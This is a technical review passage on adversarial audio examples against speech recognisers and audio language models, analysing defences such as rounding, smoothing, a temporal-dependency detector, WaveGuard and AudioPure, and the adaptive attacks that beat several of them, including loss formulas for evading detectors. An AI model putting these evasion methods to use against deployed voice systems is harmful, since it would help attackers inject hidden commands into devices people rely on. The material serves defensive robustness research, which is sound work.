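Rounding, or quantisation, replaces every audio sample with the nearest multiple of a step q. Yang and colleagues tried steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 on 16-bit samples, which range from −32,768 to 32,767. With a step of 256, any sample between −128 and 128 becomes 0, so rounding removes faint noise in the pauses between words.

Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or the median of the samples around it. If seven neighbouring samples are 100, 104, 350, 108, 112, 115 and 120, their median is 112, so the middle sample changes from 108 to 112. The spike of 350 barely affects this median, and smoothing replaces the spike itself with the median of the samples around it. An average would instead spread the spike over its neighbours.

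Downsampling keeps 8,000 samples a second instead of 16,000 and then reconstructs the rest. At the lower rate, a recording can represent only frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. Speech remains intelligible, but the attacker can no longer use the upper half of the frequency range.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. MagNet, a defence for images, uses one trained on ordinary pictures, which is meant to rebuild what those pictures have in common and leave out the perturbation. Yang and colleagues built a similar network for audio features. They cut each recording into short pieces, rebuilt each piece and joined the results, because rebuilding whole recordings at once did not work.

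### Single commands and full transcripts

The test on single words used a convolutional network that recognises ten commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", in one-second clips. The attacker used a genetic algorithm, which improves a perturbation by trial and error and needs no gradients. Without a defence, the network returned the attacker's chosen word 84% of the time. Rounding with a step of 256 reduced this to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. Median smoothing reduced the attacker's success rate to 2.7%, downsampling to 3.2% and the autoencoder to 8.2%. Yang and colleagues were unimpressed by the autoencoder's result, since a network that guessed at random among ten words would return the attacker's word 10% of the time.

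For full transcripts, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, with 50 recordings from each of two collections and the target "this is an adversarial example". The table gives the word error rate measured against what the speaker said.

| Cleaning | Common Voice, no attack | Common Voice, attacked | LibriSpeech, no attack | LibriSpeech, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 95.9% | 3.05% | 102.8% |
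| Median smoothing | 27.0% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 35.1% |
| Downsampling | 31.2% | 69.6% | 11.8% | 41.2% |
| Rounding, step 128 | 34.4% | 75.9% | 3.2% | 49.7% |
| Rounding, step 256 | 42.9% | 70.7% | 3.5% | 29.1% |
| Rounding, step 512 | 52.4% | 68.5% | 12.0% | 25.1% |
| Rounding, step 1,024 | 62.4% | 70.0% | 30.7% | 36.6% |
| Autoencoder | 57.6% | 76.5% | 30.0% | 99.4% |

None of the methods restored the original transcripts completely. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words are easier to defend because a word classifier relies on local features, whereas a transcript depends on how the audio develops over time. Their experiment does not show that this is the reason, because they also used different attacks on the two tasks.

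The attack on single words could change each sample by at most 5 units. If sample values are spread evenly, a change of 5 moves only about 2% of them across a rounding boundary when the step is 256. Rounding can shift a sample by up to 128, far more than the attack can. The attack on DeepSpeech had no cap, and its perturbations averaged about −36 dB. On a recording that peaks at 10,000, that is about 165 units, or 33 times the cap for single words, and a change of that size would move about 64% of samples across a boundary. Rounding should therefore have stopped the attack on single words more easily, regardless of the form of the output.

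The two tests also measured different things. The 2.1% is the share of clips that still produced the attacker's word, while the error rates for DeepSpeech measure how far the transcripts were from the speaker's own words. By that stricter standard, the defence was only partial for single words too. Rounding restored the correct label for 63.8% of the adversarial clips, but about a third came out as some other wrong word.

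Another experiment in the same paper allows a fairer comparison. CommanderSong is an attack that hides spoken commands in popular songs, aimed at the speech recogniser Kaldi, which returns sequences of words. Its inventors supplied 25 adversarial songs. Kaldi recognised the hidden command in all of them without cleaning, in two after downsampling, and in one after rounding or median smoothing. Cleaning therefore worked nearly as well on a sequence as on a single word, as measured by whether the attacker's command survived. This does not prove that the output format is irrelevant, because the attack and the recogniser also differed between the experiments. A more controlled test would run a gradient attack on the word classifier at −36 dB and count both surviving targets and recovered words.

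### Differences between two speech collections

The results depended heavily on the choice of recordings. With the same attack and the same target, rounding with a step of 256 reduced the error rate to 29.1% on LibriSpeech but only to 70.7% on Common Voice. Testing only on LibriSpeech could have made the defence look promising. The gap resembles the one between MNIST and CIFAR-10, except that here both collections contain speech and the recogniser's output has the same form.

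Part of the gap exists before any attack, because DeepSpeech got 27.5% of the words wrong on ordinary Common Voice recordings. Even perfect cleaning would have left many errors. Rounding raised that figure to 42.9% but barely affected LibriSpeech. One possible reason is that some Common Voice clips, which volunteers record on their own equipment, are quiet. A rounding step of 256 is small for a recording that peaks at 10,000, but it leaves only a few levels for one that peaks at 1,000.

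At a rounding step of 1,024, the error rate was 70.0% on attacked Common Voice recordings and 62.4% on ordinary ones. The attack added little damage because rounding alone ruined most of the speech.

The language model also helped the defender. With rounding at a step of 256, the error rate on attacked LibriSpeech recordings was 29.1% with a language model and 48.6% without one. On ordinary recordings, the corresponding rates were 3.5% and 16.3%. A language model can repair some of the misspelt words that remain after cleaning, but an MNIST classifier has no comparable way to correct its output.

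The autoencoder's poor reconstruction of speech is a simpler explanation for its failure than a difference in robustness properties between images and audio, which Yang and colleagues took the failure as a sign of. The autoencoder more than doubled the error rate on ordinary Common Voice recordings, from 27.5% to 57.6%. On LibriSpeech it raised the error rate about tenfold, from 3.05% to 30.0%. Their text understates this increase because it compares 30.0% with 12.4%, the baseline without a language model. MagNet's results on images depended on an autoencoder that left ordinary images recognisable, so the speech experiment was not an equal test of the same idea.

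Later cleaning with generative models has done better on ordinary speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests one such method, AudioPure, on Whisper-small. AudioPure raised the error rate on ordinary English speech only from 4.75% to 6.17% and reduced the error rate under PGD from 61.06% to 8.38%. The Mandarin results are less clear, because the reported character error rate with AudioPure is 27.67% on ordinary speech but 5.96% on recordings altered by one of the attacks. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

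### Attackers who expect the cleaning

In all the cleaning results so far, the attacker had not prepared for it. Yang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack against each method except the autoencoder, which they already considered a failure.

Downsampling and average smoothing have ordinary gradients, so the attacker can include them in the calculation. For downsampling, the attacker perturbs the samples that the defence will keep. A median also has a usable gradient, which the attacker passes back only to the sample that supplied the median.

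Rounding needs a different approach because it is flat between its jumps. Yang and colleagues made the perturbation itself a multiple of the step, and minimised

|qδ|² + c · L(x + qδ, t)

where L is the CTC loss for the target t, and the perturbation added to the recording is qδ. If the entries of δ are whole numbers, the perturbation passes through the rounding intact. For example, with q = 256, a sample of 1,200 rounds to 1,280. If the attacker adds one step, the sample becomes 1,456, which rounds to 1,536, exactly one step higher.

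The attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the method and the collection. The table gives the success rates and the loudness of the perturbations on Common Voice, where the ordinary attack's perturbation averaged −35.65 dB, or 1.7% of the recording's peak. The paper gives no success rate for average smoothing.

| Cleaning | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Relative loudness, Common Voice | Peak of δ relative to the recording | Increase in amplitude |
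|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −20.91 dB | 9% | 5.5 times |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.42 dB | 6.7% | 4.1 times |
| Average smoothing | not given | not given | −25.12 dB | 5.5% | 3.4 times |
| Rounding, step 256 | 98% | 100% | −9.48 dB | 34% | 20 times |

Yang and colleagues measured a 26 dB increase in the perturbation for the attack on rounding, which multiplies its peak by about 20. On a recording that peaks at 10,000, the perturbation's peak would grow from about 165 to about 3,360. These measurements contradict their claim that the perturbation increased only slightly and that human ears can ignore the difference.

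To support their view, they cite Carlini and Wagner's range of −15 to −45 dB as tolerable to listeners. The averages for rounding, −9.48 dB on Common Voice and −11.02 dB on LibriSpeech, are louder than that range. The range describes where most of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations fell, not what listeners can hear.

Rounding therefore looks better than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least on LibriSpeech. It raised the word error rate on ordinary recordings by about half a percentage point and forced the attacker to make the perturbation 25 dB louder. Carlini and Wagner had to make theirs only about 15 dB louder to prepare for MP3 compression. The extra loudness helps the defender only if someone is there to hear it, since a loud perturbation still works on a device in an empty room.

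The attack on rounding was also probably far from the best possible one. Moving every sample by whole steps makes the perturbation louder than necessary, because many samples lie close to a boundary. A sample of 1,400 rounds to 1,280, but adding 10 makes it round to 1,536, so a change of 10 in the recording changes the recogniser's input by 256. An attacker who looked for such samples, or used the straight-through estimator, might succeed with a much quieter perturbation. The 26 dB figure applies only to the attack tested, and rounding could hinder a better attack much less.

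Newer tests of input cleaning often omit attackers who adapt to the defence. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced Whisper-small's error rate under PGD to 16.28%, but the attacker computed the perturbations without the filter. Even so, VMI-FGSM, whose perturbations transfer better, still caused error rates of about 42% with either the filter or AudioPure. The feature attack caused error rates of 68% with the filter and 71% with AudioPure. A perturbation that has already passed through a vocoder may contain little that a cleaning step can remove.

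*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tests input cleaning on language models that accept audio. Compression with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped the paper's targeted attack almost every time. Noise reduction at full strength let 70% of attacks through when the model received the original adversarial file, but none when it received an iPhone recording of that audio. The paper warns that an attacker who knew about these defences could adapt to them.

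### Comparing part of a transcript with the whole

Yang and colleagues' detector transcribes a whole recording, then only the first part of it, usually the first half. If the two transcripts differ for that first part, the detector flags the recording but does not try to repair it. The researchers call the property behind this test temporal dependency, meaning that neighbouring stretches of real speech are related.

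Here is one of their examples, with the attacker's target "hey google":

| Recording | Transcript of the whole | Transcript of the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Original | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Adversarial | hey google | he is |

The detector compares the transcript of the first half of the recording with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. If it ignores spaces, the original recording gives "thengoodbyesaidtheraps" and "thengoodbyesaidtherats", which differ in one letter out of 22, or about 5%. The adversarial recording gives "heis" and "heyg", which differ in two out of four, or 50%. A threshold between these values separates the two recordings.

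The same thing happened with longer targets. When the target was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", DeepSpeech transcribed the first half of the recording alone as "he goes cancer", because the attacker had tuned the perturbation for the full recording.

With the word error rate between the two transcripts as its suspicion score, the detector reached an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. An LSTM trained directly to tell adversarial recordings from ordinary ones reached only 0.712 and 0.645. Comparing character errors over the first four-fifths of a recording gave the best result, an AUC of 0.969. The detector also detected all the CommanderSong recordings.

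The test needs recordings of a minimum length. Yang and colleagues did not try it on one-second commands because they thought these had too little temporal structure. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) also list the need for a minimum length as a limitation in *DistriBlock*, a paper on another detector. MNIST is an even more extreme case, because a digit's label has no part that the label for half the image should match.

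The detector also depends on how much later audio the recogniser uses. Yang and colleagues used a bidirectional DeepSpeech, in which the end of a recording influences the transcript of the beginning. Removing the second half therefore changes the network's calculations throughout the first half. Mozilla's later version runs forward only and uses just nine frames (180 milliseconds) of later audio. Cutting off the second half would change its output only in the last nine frames before the cut, unless the decoder or language model revised earlier words. Both adversarial and ordinary recordings should then pass the test almost every time. The detector therefore seems to measure a property of the bidirectional network as much as a property of speech.

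### Three attempts to fool the detector

Yang and colleagues did try to beat their own detector, with three attacks that use knowledge of where it cuts the recording.

The segment attack perturbs only the first part of a recording, aiming to make the transcripts of that part and of the whole agree. It succeeded on 2% of the 50 recordings in each collection. In one example, the target transcript was "this is an adversarial example", but DeepSpeech returned "this is an adversarial losin ver". The last letters come from the original speaker, who says "lost in reverie" in the unperturbed half. The attack had little chance of succeeding because an attacker who leaves that half alone has no direct way to remove its words, so its failure is poor evidence that temporal dependency protects the recogniser.

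The concatenation attack perturbs the two parts separately and then joins them. In one version, the target was "this is an" for the first part and "adversarial example" for the second. Each perturbation worked alone, but when the parts were joined, DeepSpeech returned "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly the original sentence. In another version, the target was the whole phrase for the first part and silence for the second, and this attack also failed. Yang and colleagues see these results as strong evidence for temporal dependency. The results do show that a perturbation tuned on half a recording may stop working when the other half is added. An attacker can respond by tuning the perturbation on the joined recording.

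Their combination attack did that. It minimised

|δ|² + c · (L(x + δ, t) + L((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ))

where (x + δ)ₖ is the first part of the adversarial recording and tₖ is the corresponding part of the target phrase. The next table gives the detector's AUC, using word errors, for different choices of where the attacker and the detector cut. "Random" means anywhere from 20% to 80% of the way through.

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at 2/3 | Detector cuts at 3/4 | Detector cuts at random |
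|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

When both sides used the same cut, the AUC fell to about 0.6, close to guessing. Yang and colleagues instead emphasised the last column and concluded that a detector with a random cut appears robust in all cases. That overstates even their own results, since an AUC of 0.734 is well below 0.93.

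The attacker's fixed cuts were also all at the halfway point or later, while half of the detector's random cuts fall before it. An attacker who never prepares for early cuts should expect to fail on many of them.

### The 2020 attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences. Nearly all had been published with their inventors' own adaptive tests, but the new attacks beat every one. The researchers included the temporal-dependency detector because it was the only defence outside image classification that they had seen at the three leading machine-learning conferences.

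Before running anything, they were confident that the original test was flawed. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on the size of the perturbation, but their attack failed on many recordings. An attacker with no limit must eventually succeed, if only by drowning out the original audio with clear speech of the target phrase, which would pass the detector. The same reasoning casts doubt on the failed attack on DeepSpeech's dropout detector.

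Tramèr and colleagues thought the combination attack was already almost the right one. They minimised nearly the same loss:

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′ₚᵣₑ), tₚᵣₑ)

Here x′ is the adversarial recording, x′ₚᵣₑ is its first part, f is the recogniser, and tₚᵣₑ is the start of the target phrase. At each step, the attack set tₚᵣₑ to have as many characters as the current transcript of x′ₚᵣₑ.

Suppose the target is "this is an adversarial example" and the first half of the audio is currently transcribed as "thes on adequate", which has 16 characters including spaces. The attack pushes this transcript towards the first 16 characters of the target, "this is an adver". If the transcript shrinks to 12 characters at a later step, the goal becomes "this is an a".

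Tramèr and colleagues take the characters for the first half from the attack's target phrase, not from the current transcript of the full recording. Early in the attack, that transcript still contains the speaker's words, so using it would make one part of the loss pull the first half towards the original sentence while the other pulled the whole recording towards the target phrase.

To handle random cuts, they required the attack to work for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, and found that it then also worked for cuts in between. Once DeepSpeech returned the target and the transcripts of the first parts matched it exactly, they lowered the limit on the perturbation and continued, as in the ordinary attack.

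Every attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 units, compared with 41 without the detector, an increase of 12%, or 1 dB. Rounding had forced Yang and colleagues' attacker to increase the perturbation by 26 dB. Tramèr and colleagues don't report how many recordings they used for this test, but a 100% success rate with such a small increase is strong evidence that the detector adds little protection.

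### What the original test missed

Nobody has established exactly why the combination attack did so much worse. Yang and colleagues did not release its code, and Tramèr and colleagues could only offer guesses. One was that the loss needed separate weights for the full recording and its first part, but their own attack worked with a single weight. Another was a mistake in the procedure that gradually lowers the limit on the perturbation, which they knew from experience to be hard to debug.

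The published formulas suggest another possible explanation. In the concatenation attack, the target for the first half of the recording was the first half of the phrase. If the combination attack used the same fixed split, its target was stricter than necessary, because the detector accepts any number of letters from "hey google" in the first half as long as they are the right ones. A fixed split forces the attacker to spread the phrase evenly over the recording, while the method of Tramèr and colleagues lets the letters fall wherever they are easiest to produce. The missing early cuts may also have contributed, but they can't explain why the AUC was still above 0.6 at most of the cuts the attacker had prepared for.

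Choosing the cut at random gave the detector no lasting protection, because an attacker had to guess only one number between 0.2 and 0.8, and three well-spaced guesses covered the range. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't rely on it in a principled way. Randomised smoothing does rely on it in this way, because its guarantee comes from the noise.

They leave a stricter detector as an exercise for the reader. It would transcribe each half of the recording separately and check that the joined transcripts match the transcript of the whole. An attacker could add a third term to the loss that pushes the second half to transcribe as the rest of the phrase. This should work for the same reason as before, since clear speech with a pause in the middle would pass. The attack might need a louder perturbation. The detector might also raise more false alarms,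 because cutting an ordinary recording in the middle of a word can garble both halves.

### Attacks that ignored the detector

Two other attacks evaded the temporal-dependency test without including it in their calculations. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an untargeted attack that removes some of a recording's frequency components and needs no knowledge of the recogniser. The detector's AUC was 0.527 on 266 recordings altered this way and 534 ordinary ones, all transcribed by Google's speech service. The 20% of altered recordings that produced no transcript were discarded before the test.

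This result makes sense because the detector looks for disagreement between the transcript of the first half and the matching part of the full transcript. A targeted attack must produce the attacker's chosen sentence across the whole recording, and cutting the recording can disrupt that. An attack that only removes frequencies has no target sentence. It damages the first half in much the same way whether or not the second half follows, so the two transcripts contain similar mistakes and agree.

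Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, used a targeted attack that keeps the shape of the original waveform by limiting the change to each sample to a fixed share of its value, 20% in most of their experiments. Loud samples can change a lot and silent ones not at all, so the attack adds no hiss to the pauses. When the target was "transfer to bob ten dollars", the first half of the recording was transcribed as "transfer to bob", which matches the start of the full transcript, as the detector's test requires. With a cut at the halfway point, the detector's AUC was 0.524, compared with 0.930 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

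Zhang and colleagues explain the drop from 0.930 to 0.524 by the preserved shape of the waveform, but their comparison mixes two recognisers. They attacked Wav2letter+, a convolutional network, while their figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack match, to the third decimal, those that Yang and colleagues had published for DeepSpeech. A convolutional network has no recurrent state to carry information from the end of a recording back to the beginning, so cutting the recording may disturb its transcripts less under any attack. Running Carlini and Wagner's attack on Wav2letter+ would show how much of the drop comes from the new attack and how much from the recogniser.

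## WaveGuard and the claim that speech is harder to attack

Yang and colleagues judged input cleaning by whether it restored the speaker's words, and by that standard it mostly failed. Cleaning that doesn't restore the words can still be used to detect an attack if it changes the transcript of an adversarial recording and leaves ordinary transcripts alone. Hussain and colleagues built WaveGuard on this idea and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

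Two versions of WaveGuard held up well against an attacker who knew how they worked. Hussain and colleagues concluded that lessons from image defences do not all apply to speech, partly because a whole transcript is harder to control than a single label. Their results are good evidence that some transformations are much harder to bypass than others, but weaker evidence that having to control a whole transcript is what makes the attack harder.

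### Two transcripts of one recording

WaveGuard transcribes a recording before and after applying a transformation to it, and flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts is above a threshold. In the paper's illustration, DeepSpeech transcribes an adversarial recording as "browse to evil dot com" and the transformed version as "how is the weather", which gives an error rate of 0.72. The thresholds for DeepSpeech were between 0.32 and 0.48, depending on the transformation.

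Three of the five transformations resemble the cleaning methods that Yang and colleagues had tried. One rounds each sample to 6 bits, in steps of 1,024 on the 16-bit scale. Another keeps 6,000 samples a second and interpolates the rest. The third weakens frequencies far above or below the middle of the recording's spectrum. The other two reduce the speech to a compact description and rebuild the waveform from it.

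Mel inversion starts by computing a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, which discards the phase of the sound waves and merges neighbouring frequencies. To reconstruct the audio, the software undoes the logarithm and estimates the full spectrum from the 80 bands. It then uses an iterative algorithm such as Griffin-Lim to find phases that fit this spectrum, and converts the result into a waveform. Unlike the neural vocoders that Mehlman and Sreeram used, this method needs no training.

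Hussain and colleagues found that mel inversion does not fully preserve the information DeepSpeech uses, including the perturbation, even though DeepSpeech computes its own features from mel bands. Mel inversion only estimates the spectrum and the phases, and the errors are large enough to change the features that DeepSpeech computes from the rebuilt audio.

Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a sound source, the vocal cords, followed by a filter, the vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

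x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

Here e(n) is the prediction error. For a pure 500 Hz tone sampled 16,000 times a second, two coefficients are enough, because each sample is 1.96 times the previous one minus the one before that. If two consecutive samples are 195 and 383, the next is 1.96 × 383 − 195, or 556. Speech needs more coefficients, and they change as the mouth moves. WaveGuard computes 20 of them for each 25-millisecond window, choosing the values that minimise the average of e(n)².

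It then replaces e(n) with random noise and runs the noise through the filter. The result should sound roughly like a whisper, since the pitch of the voice was in e(n), but the filter carries most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another. Each window has 20 coefficients and a new window starts every 200 samples, so there are a tenth as many coefficients as original samples. A perturbation can survive only by changing these coefficients, which Hussain and colleagues describe as changing the phonetic content of the speech.

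### Attackers who do not know about WaveGuard

The test used the first 100 recordings of the Common Voice test set, as Carlini and Wagner had done, with a target chosen at random from four phrases. Every transformation reached an AUC of at least 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Detection accuracy was 99% or 100% against Qin and colleagues' attack on Google's Lingvo recogniser, which was hidden by auditory masking. In one example, that attack had turned "this is no place for you" into "hey google", and four of the five transformations restored the original sentence exactly.

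WaveGuard did less well against a universal perturbation, a single noise that causes errors when added to almost any recording. Accuracy ranged from 83% with LPC to 92% with mel inversion. This attack has no target phrase, so the adversarial transcript often stays fairly close to the original and changes less after the transformation. The attack also failed on 19% of the recordings by the paper's criterion, and in those there was little for the detector to find.

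WaveGuard needs no retraining, but it has to transcribe each recording twice. DeepSpeech took about 2.5 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor. Mel inversion added 0.6 seconds and LPC added 0.8. The two transcriptions can run in parallel.

### An attack on both transcripts

An attacker who knows about WaveGuard needs the recording and its transformed version to give the same transcript. Hussain and colleagues therefore added a second CTC loss to the usual one:

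minimise c · |δ|² + c₁ · L(x + δ, t) + c₂ · L(g(x + δ), t), with no sample changing by more than ε

WaveGuard ran the attack for 5,000 steps with c₁ and c₂ set to 1 and c set to 0, lowering the perturbation limit by a fifth whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly. The attack used the real transformation in the forward pass and approximated its gradient in the backward pass. The straight-through estimate was enough for rounding and filtering, but downsampling, mel inversion and LPC were given differentiable versions. WaveGuard also fixed the random noise in LPC and revealed it to the attacker, which makes the test stricter.

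The table gives the results on DeepSpeech, with all sizes on the 16-bit scale. The recordings peak at about 15,000.

| Transformation | Starting limit ε | Mean peak of δ | Target from the recording | Target from the transformed recording | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
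| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Filtering, rounding and downsampling gave almost no protection. An AUC below 0.5 means the adversarial recordings usually had more consistent transcripts than the ordinary ones.

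The result for rounding also suggests that Yang and colleagues needed 26 dB to get past a step of 256 mostly because their attack was weak. Here the step was four times as large and the attacker had to fool two transcriptions, yet the perturbation needed to be only about 9 dB louder. Its peak of 215 is less than half a step, so it must have worked by pushing samples across rounding boundaries they were already close to.

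Mel inversion and LPC did much better. Their AUC fell below 0.5 only when the perturbation reached about 15% of the recording's peak, which is easy to hear and around 30 times as large as on the undefended recogniser. However, Hussain and colleagues tested no limit between 1,000 and 4,000, so both defences, especially LPC, could fail at limits well below 2,000.

AUC also makes the decline look more sudden than it was. With the same thresholds, mel inversion and LPC had classified all the ordinary recordings correctly, so the number of missed attacks follows from the reported detection accuracies. At a limit of 500, mel inversion missed 9 of 100 adversarial recordings and LPC missed 28. At 1,000, they missed 32 and 55. Some of these recordings may not have produced the target phrase, and the paper does not give the share that both produced it and escaped detection, which would be the most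 useful number for a user.

### The argument from time steps

Hussain and colleagues explain the difference between images and speech in four steps:

1. Adaptive attacks have broken image defences that transform the input.
2. An image attacker only has to find an image that gets the same wrong label before and after the transformation.
3. A speech attacker has to produce the target symbols at every time step, both before and after the transformation, and each symbol also depends on other parts of the recording.
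4. A speech attacker therefore needs a large perturbation, "even for simple transformation functions".

Their results contradict the last step. With filtering, the perturbation had to be only 14% larger than with no defence. All five transformations protected the same recogniser against the same kind of attack, so the form of the output cannot explain why mel inversion required a perturbation 27 times as large as filtering did. That difference must come from the transformation or from how well the attack handled it. Sequence output might still make a difficult transformation harder to beat, but these results cannot show by how much.

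The third step is also too strong for a CTC recogniser. The attacker doesn't need a particular symbol in each frame, only an alignment that reduces to the target phrase. "Hey google" has ten characters, so most of the 200 frames in a four-second clip can be blanks or repeated letters. The two versions of the recording can also use different alignments. Their transcripts don't have to match exactly to escape detection, because WaveGuard tolerates an error rate of about a third, so the attack's goal of two perfect matches was stricter than necessary.

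More frames also give the attacker more samples to change. A four-second clip has 320 new samples for each frame. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values for its single label, and a colour photograph of the usual size has about 150,000. By this rough count, an attacker has fewer values to change per decision in speech than in photographs, which favours Hussain and colleagues' claim. But the ratio stays the same however long the recording is, so a longer sequence is not automatically harder to control.

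Carlini and Wagner's results on undefended DeepSpeech suggest the same. Longer recordings were easier to attack. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB, so 20 more characters would add 2 dB, whereas mel inversion added 30 dB. A defended recogniser might behave differently. Running the adaptive attack on WaveGuard with recordings and targets of several lengths would test this.

### Signs of a weak attack

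With perturbations limited to 500, the attack on mel inversion produced the target phrase from the untransformed recording in only 34% of cases. Without a defence, the same kind of attack always succeeded, with perturbations that peaked at 81 on average. So perturbations that satisfied the first half of the loss existed well within the limit, but the optimiser usually failed to end on one.

This doesn't prove that a perturbation satisfying both halves existed. Reducing one loss may have increased the other, and with equal weights the optimiser may have accepted a worse value for the first to improve the second. This test doesn't show whether mel inversion leaves few quiet perturbations or whether the attack missed them. Trying other weights, more steps, or a start from a perturbation that already fools the undefended recogniser would help distinguish the two.

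Another experiment in the paper shows that a faulty attack can make a defence look unbreakable. Hussain and colleagues first attacked LPC with the straight-through estimate. They raised the perturbation limit from 2,000 to 16,000, by which point the perturbation was louder than the speech, and WaveGuard still detected every attack. At that volume, a clear recording of the target phrase would have got past LPC, so the attack must have been faulty. With a better gradient, the attack beat the same defence at a mean peak of 2,167.

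The better gradient for mel inversion may still have been poor. It had to pass back through every round of the phase-finding algorithm, and the attack computed it with a different implementation of the transformation from the one used in the forward run. Since DeepSpeech discards phase, an attacker might do better by skipping the phase-finding when computing the gradient and estimating the recogniser's features directly from the 80 mel bands. A similar shortcut broke the image defence SAP after the more exact gradient had failed.

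Mehlman and Sreeram's results with MelGAN and no added noise also suggest that a mel spectrogram offers little protection by itself. But their attacker didn't have to produce a target phrase or make two transcripts agree, so WaveGuard's mel version may still be stronger.

Hussain and colleagues also tried attacks made for the undefended recogniser, scaling up the perturbations to a peak of 8,000. WaveGuard still detected almost all of them, with an AUC of 0.99. They contrast this with images, where attacks on an undefended model often work on a defended one. However, making a perturbation larger does not adapt it to the transformation, and the transcripts of the transformed recordings moved further from the target as the perturbation grew. The test is therefore little evidence of how WaveGuard would perform against an attacker who tunes the perturbation on both the original and transformed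 recordings.

*Catch Me If You Can* (2021) describes a later test of WaveGuard, but the test used a black-box attack, so it does not show whether mel inversion or LPC would withstand a stronger white-box attack.

### Spoken digits with one label each

A classifier of single spoken words can help separate the effect of the waveform from that of the transcript, because it takes audio as input but, like an MNIST classifier, returns only one label. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested their defence AudioPure on this task, using one-second recordings of the digits zero to nine.

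AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. It first adds a little noise to the recording:

x′ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z

where z is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ is slightly below 1. The added noise is meant to swamp the perturbation. The model then removes the noise in a few steps, three by default, and the classifier receives the result. The diffusion model has learned from ordinary speech, so it should return something close to ordinary speech, without the perturbation.

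Wu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and computed the gradient through all the noise-removal steps. The table shows the share of digits that the classifier still labelled correctly after 100 steps of PGD. In the third column, the attack could change each sample by at most 0.002, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale. In the last, the perturbation could have a Euclidean length of at most 0.253.

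| Defence | No attack | Limit on each sample | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Downsampling | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| AudioPure's method applied to spectrograms | 99% | 71% | 49% |

In the AudioPure tests, the model outputs a single label, yet simple cleaning fails just as it does on DeepSpeech, and rebuilding the audio works much better. WaveGuard's pattern of results can therefore appear even when the attacker has no output sequence to control. This is the clearest evidence against the transcript being the main reason mel inversion and LPC held up, although the comparison is imperfect because AudioPure corrects inputs and WaveGuard flags them.

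The attack on AudioPure also passed some basic checks. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps, and averaging the gradient over several random runs made little difference. When Wu and colleagues used five noise-removal steps and raised the limit on the change per sample, accuracy fell to 67% at 0.02, 42% at 0.03 and 0% at 0.05. But these are the designers' own tests, and such tests have often missed a stronger attack.

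The last row of the table shows the risk of borrowing methods from images. A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, so Wu and colleagues treated it as a picture and cleaned it with an image diffusion model. This version did better than the waveform version on ordinary digits but much worse against a determined attacker. They suggest this is because a spectrogram contains too little of the original audio. But the two diffusion models also differed in design and training, so the input format may not be the only cause. Running only ten steps of PGD would have hidden the problem, because at that point, under the limit on each sample, the spectrogram version scored 92% and the waveform version 89%.

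They also adapted DefenseGAN, an image defence that replaces each input with the closest one a generator can produce. It got 8% of digits right without an attack, worse than guessing. The generator therefore failed to reproduce speech, as did the autoencoder that Yang and colleagues tested, so the result is not evidence about whether the idea resists attacks.

Randomised smoothing is easier when the output is a single label, because the system can take a vote over its outputs for the noisy copies. Wu and colleagues used AudioPure to certify 35% of digits against any perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with 100,000 copies per recording and the lower of two noise levels.

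### Purification since 2023

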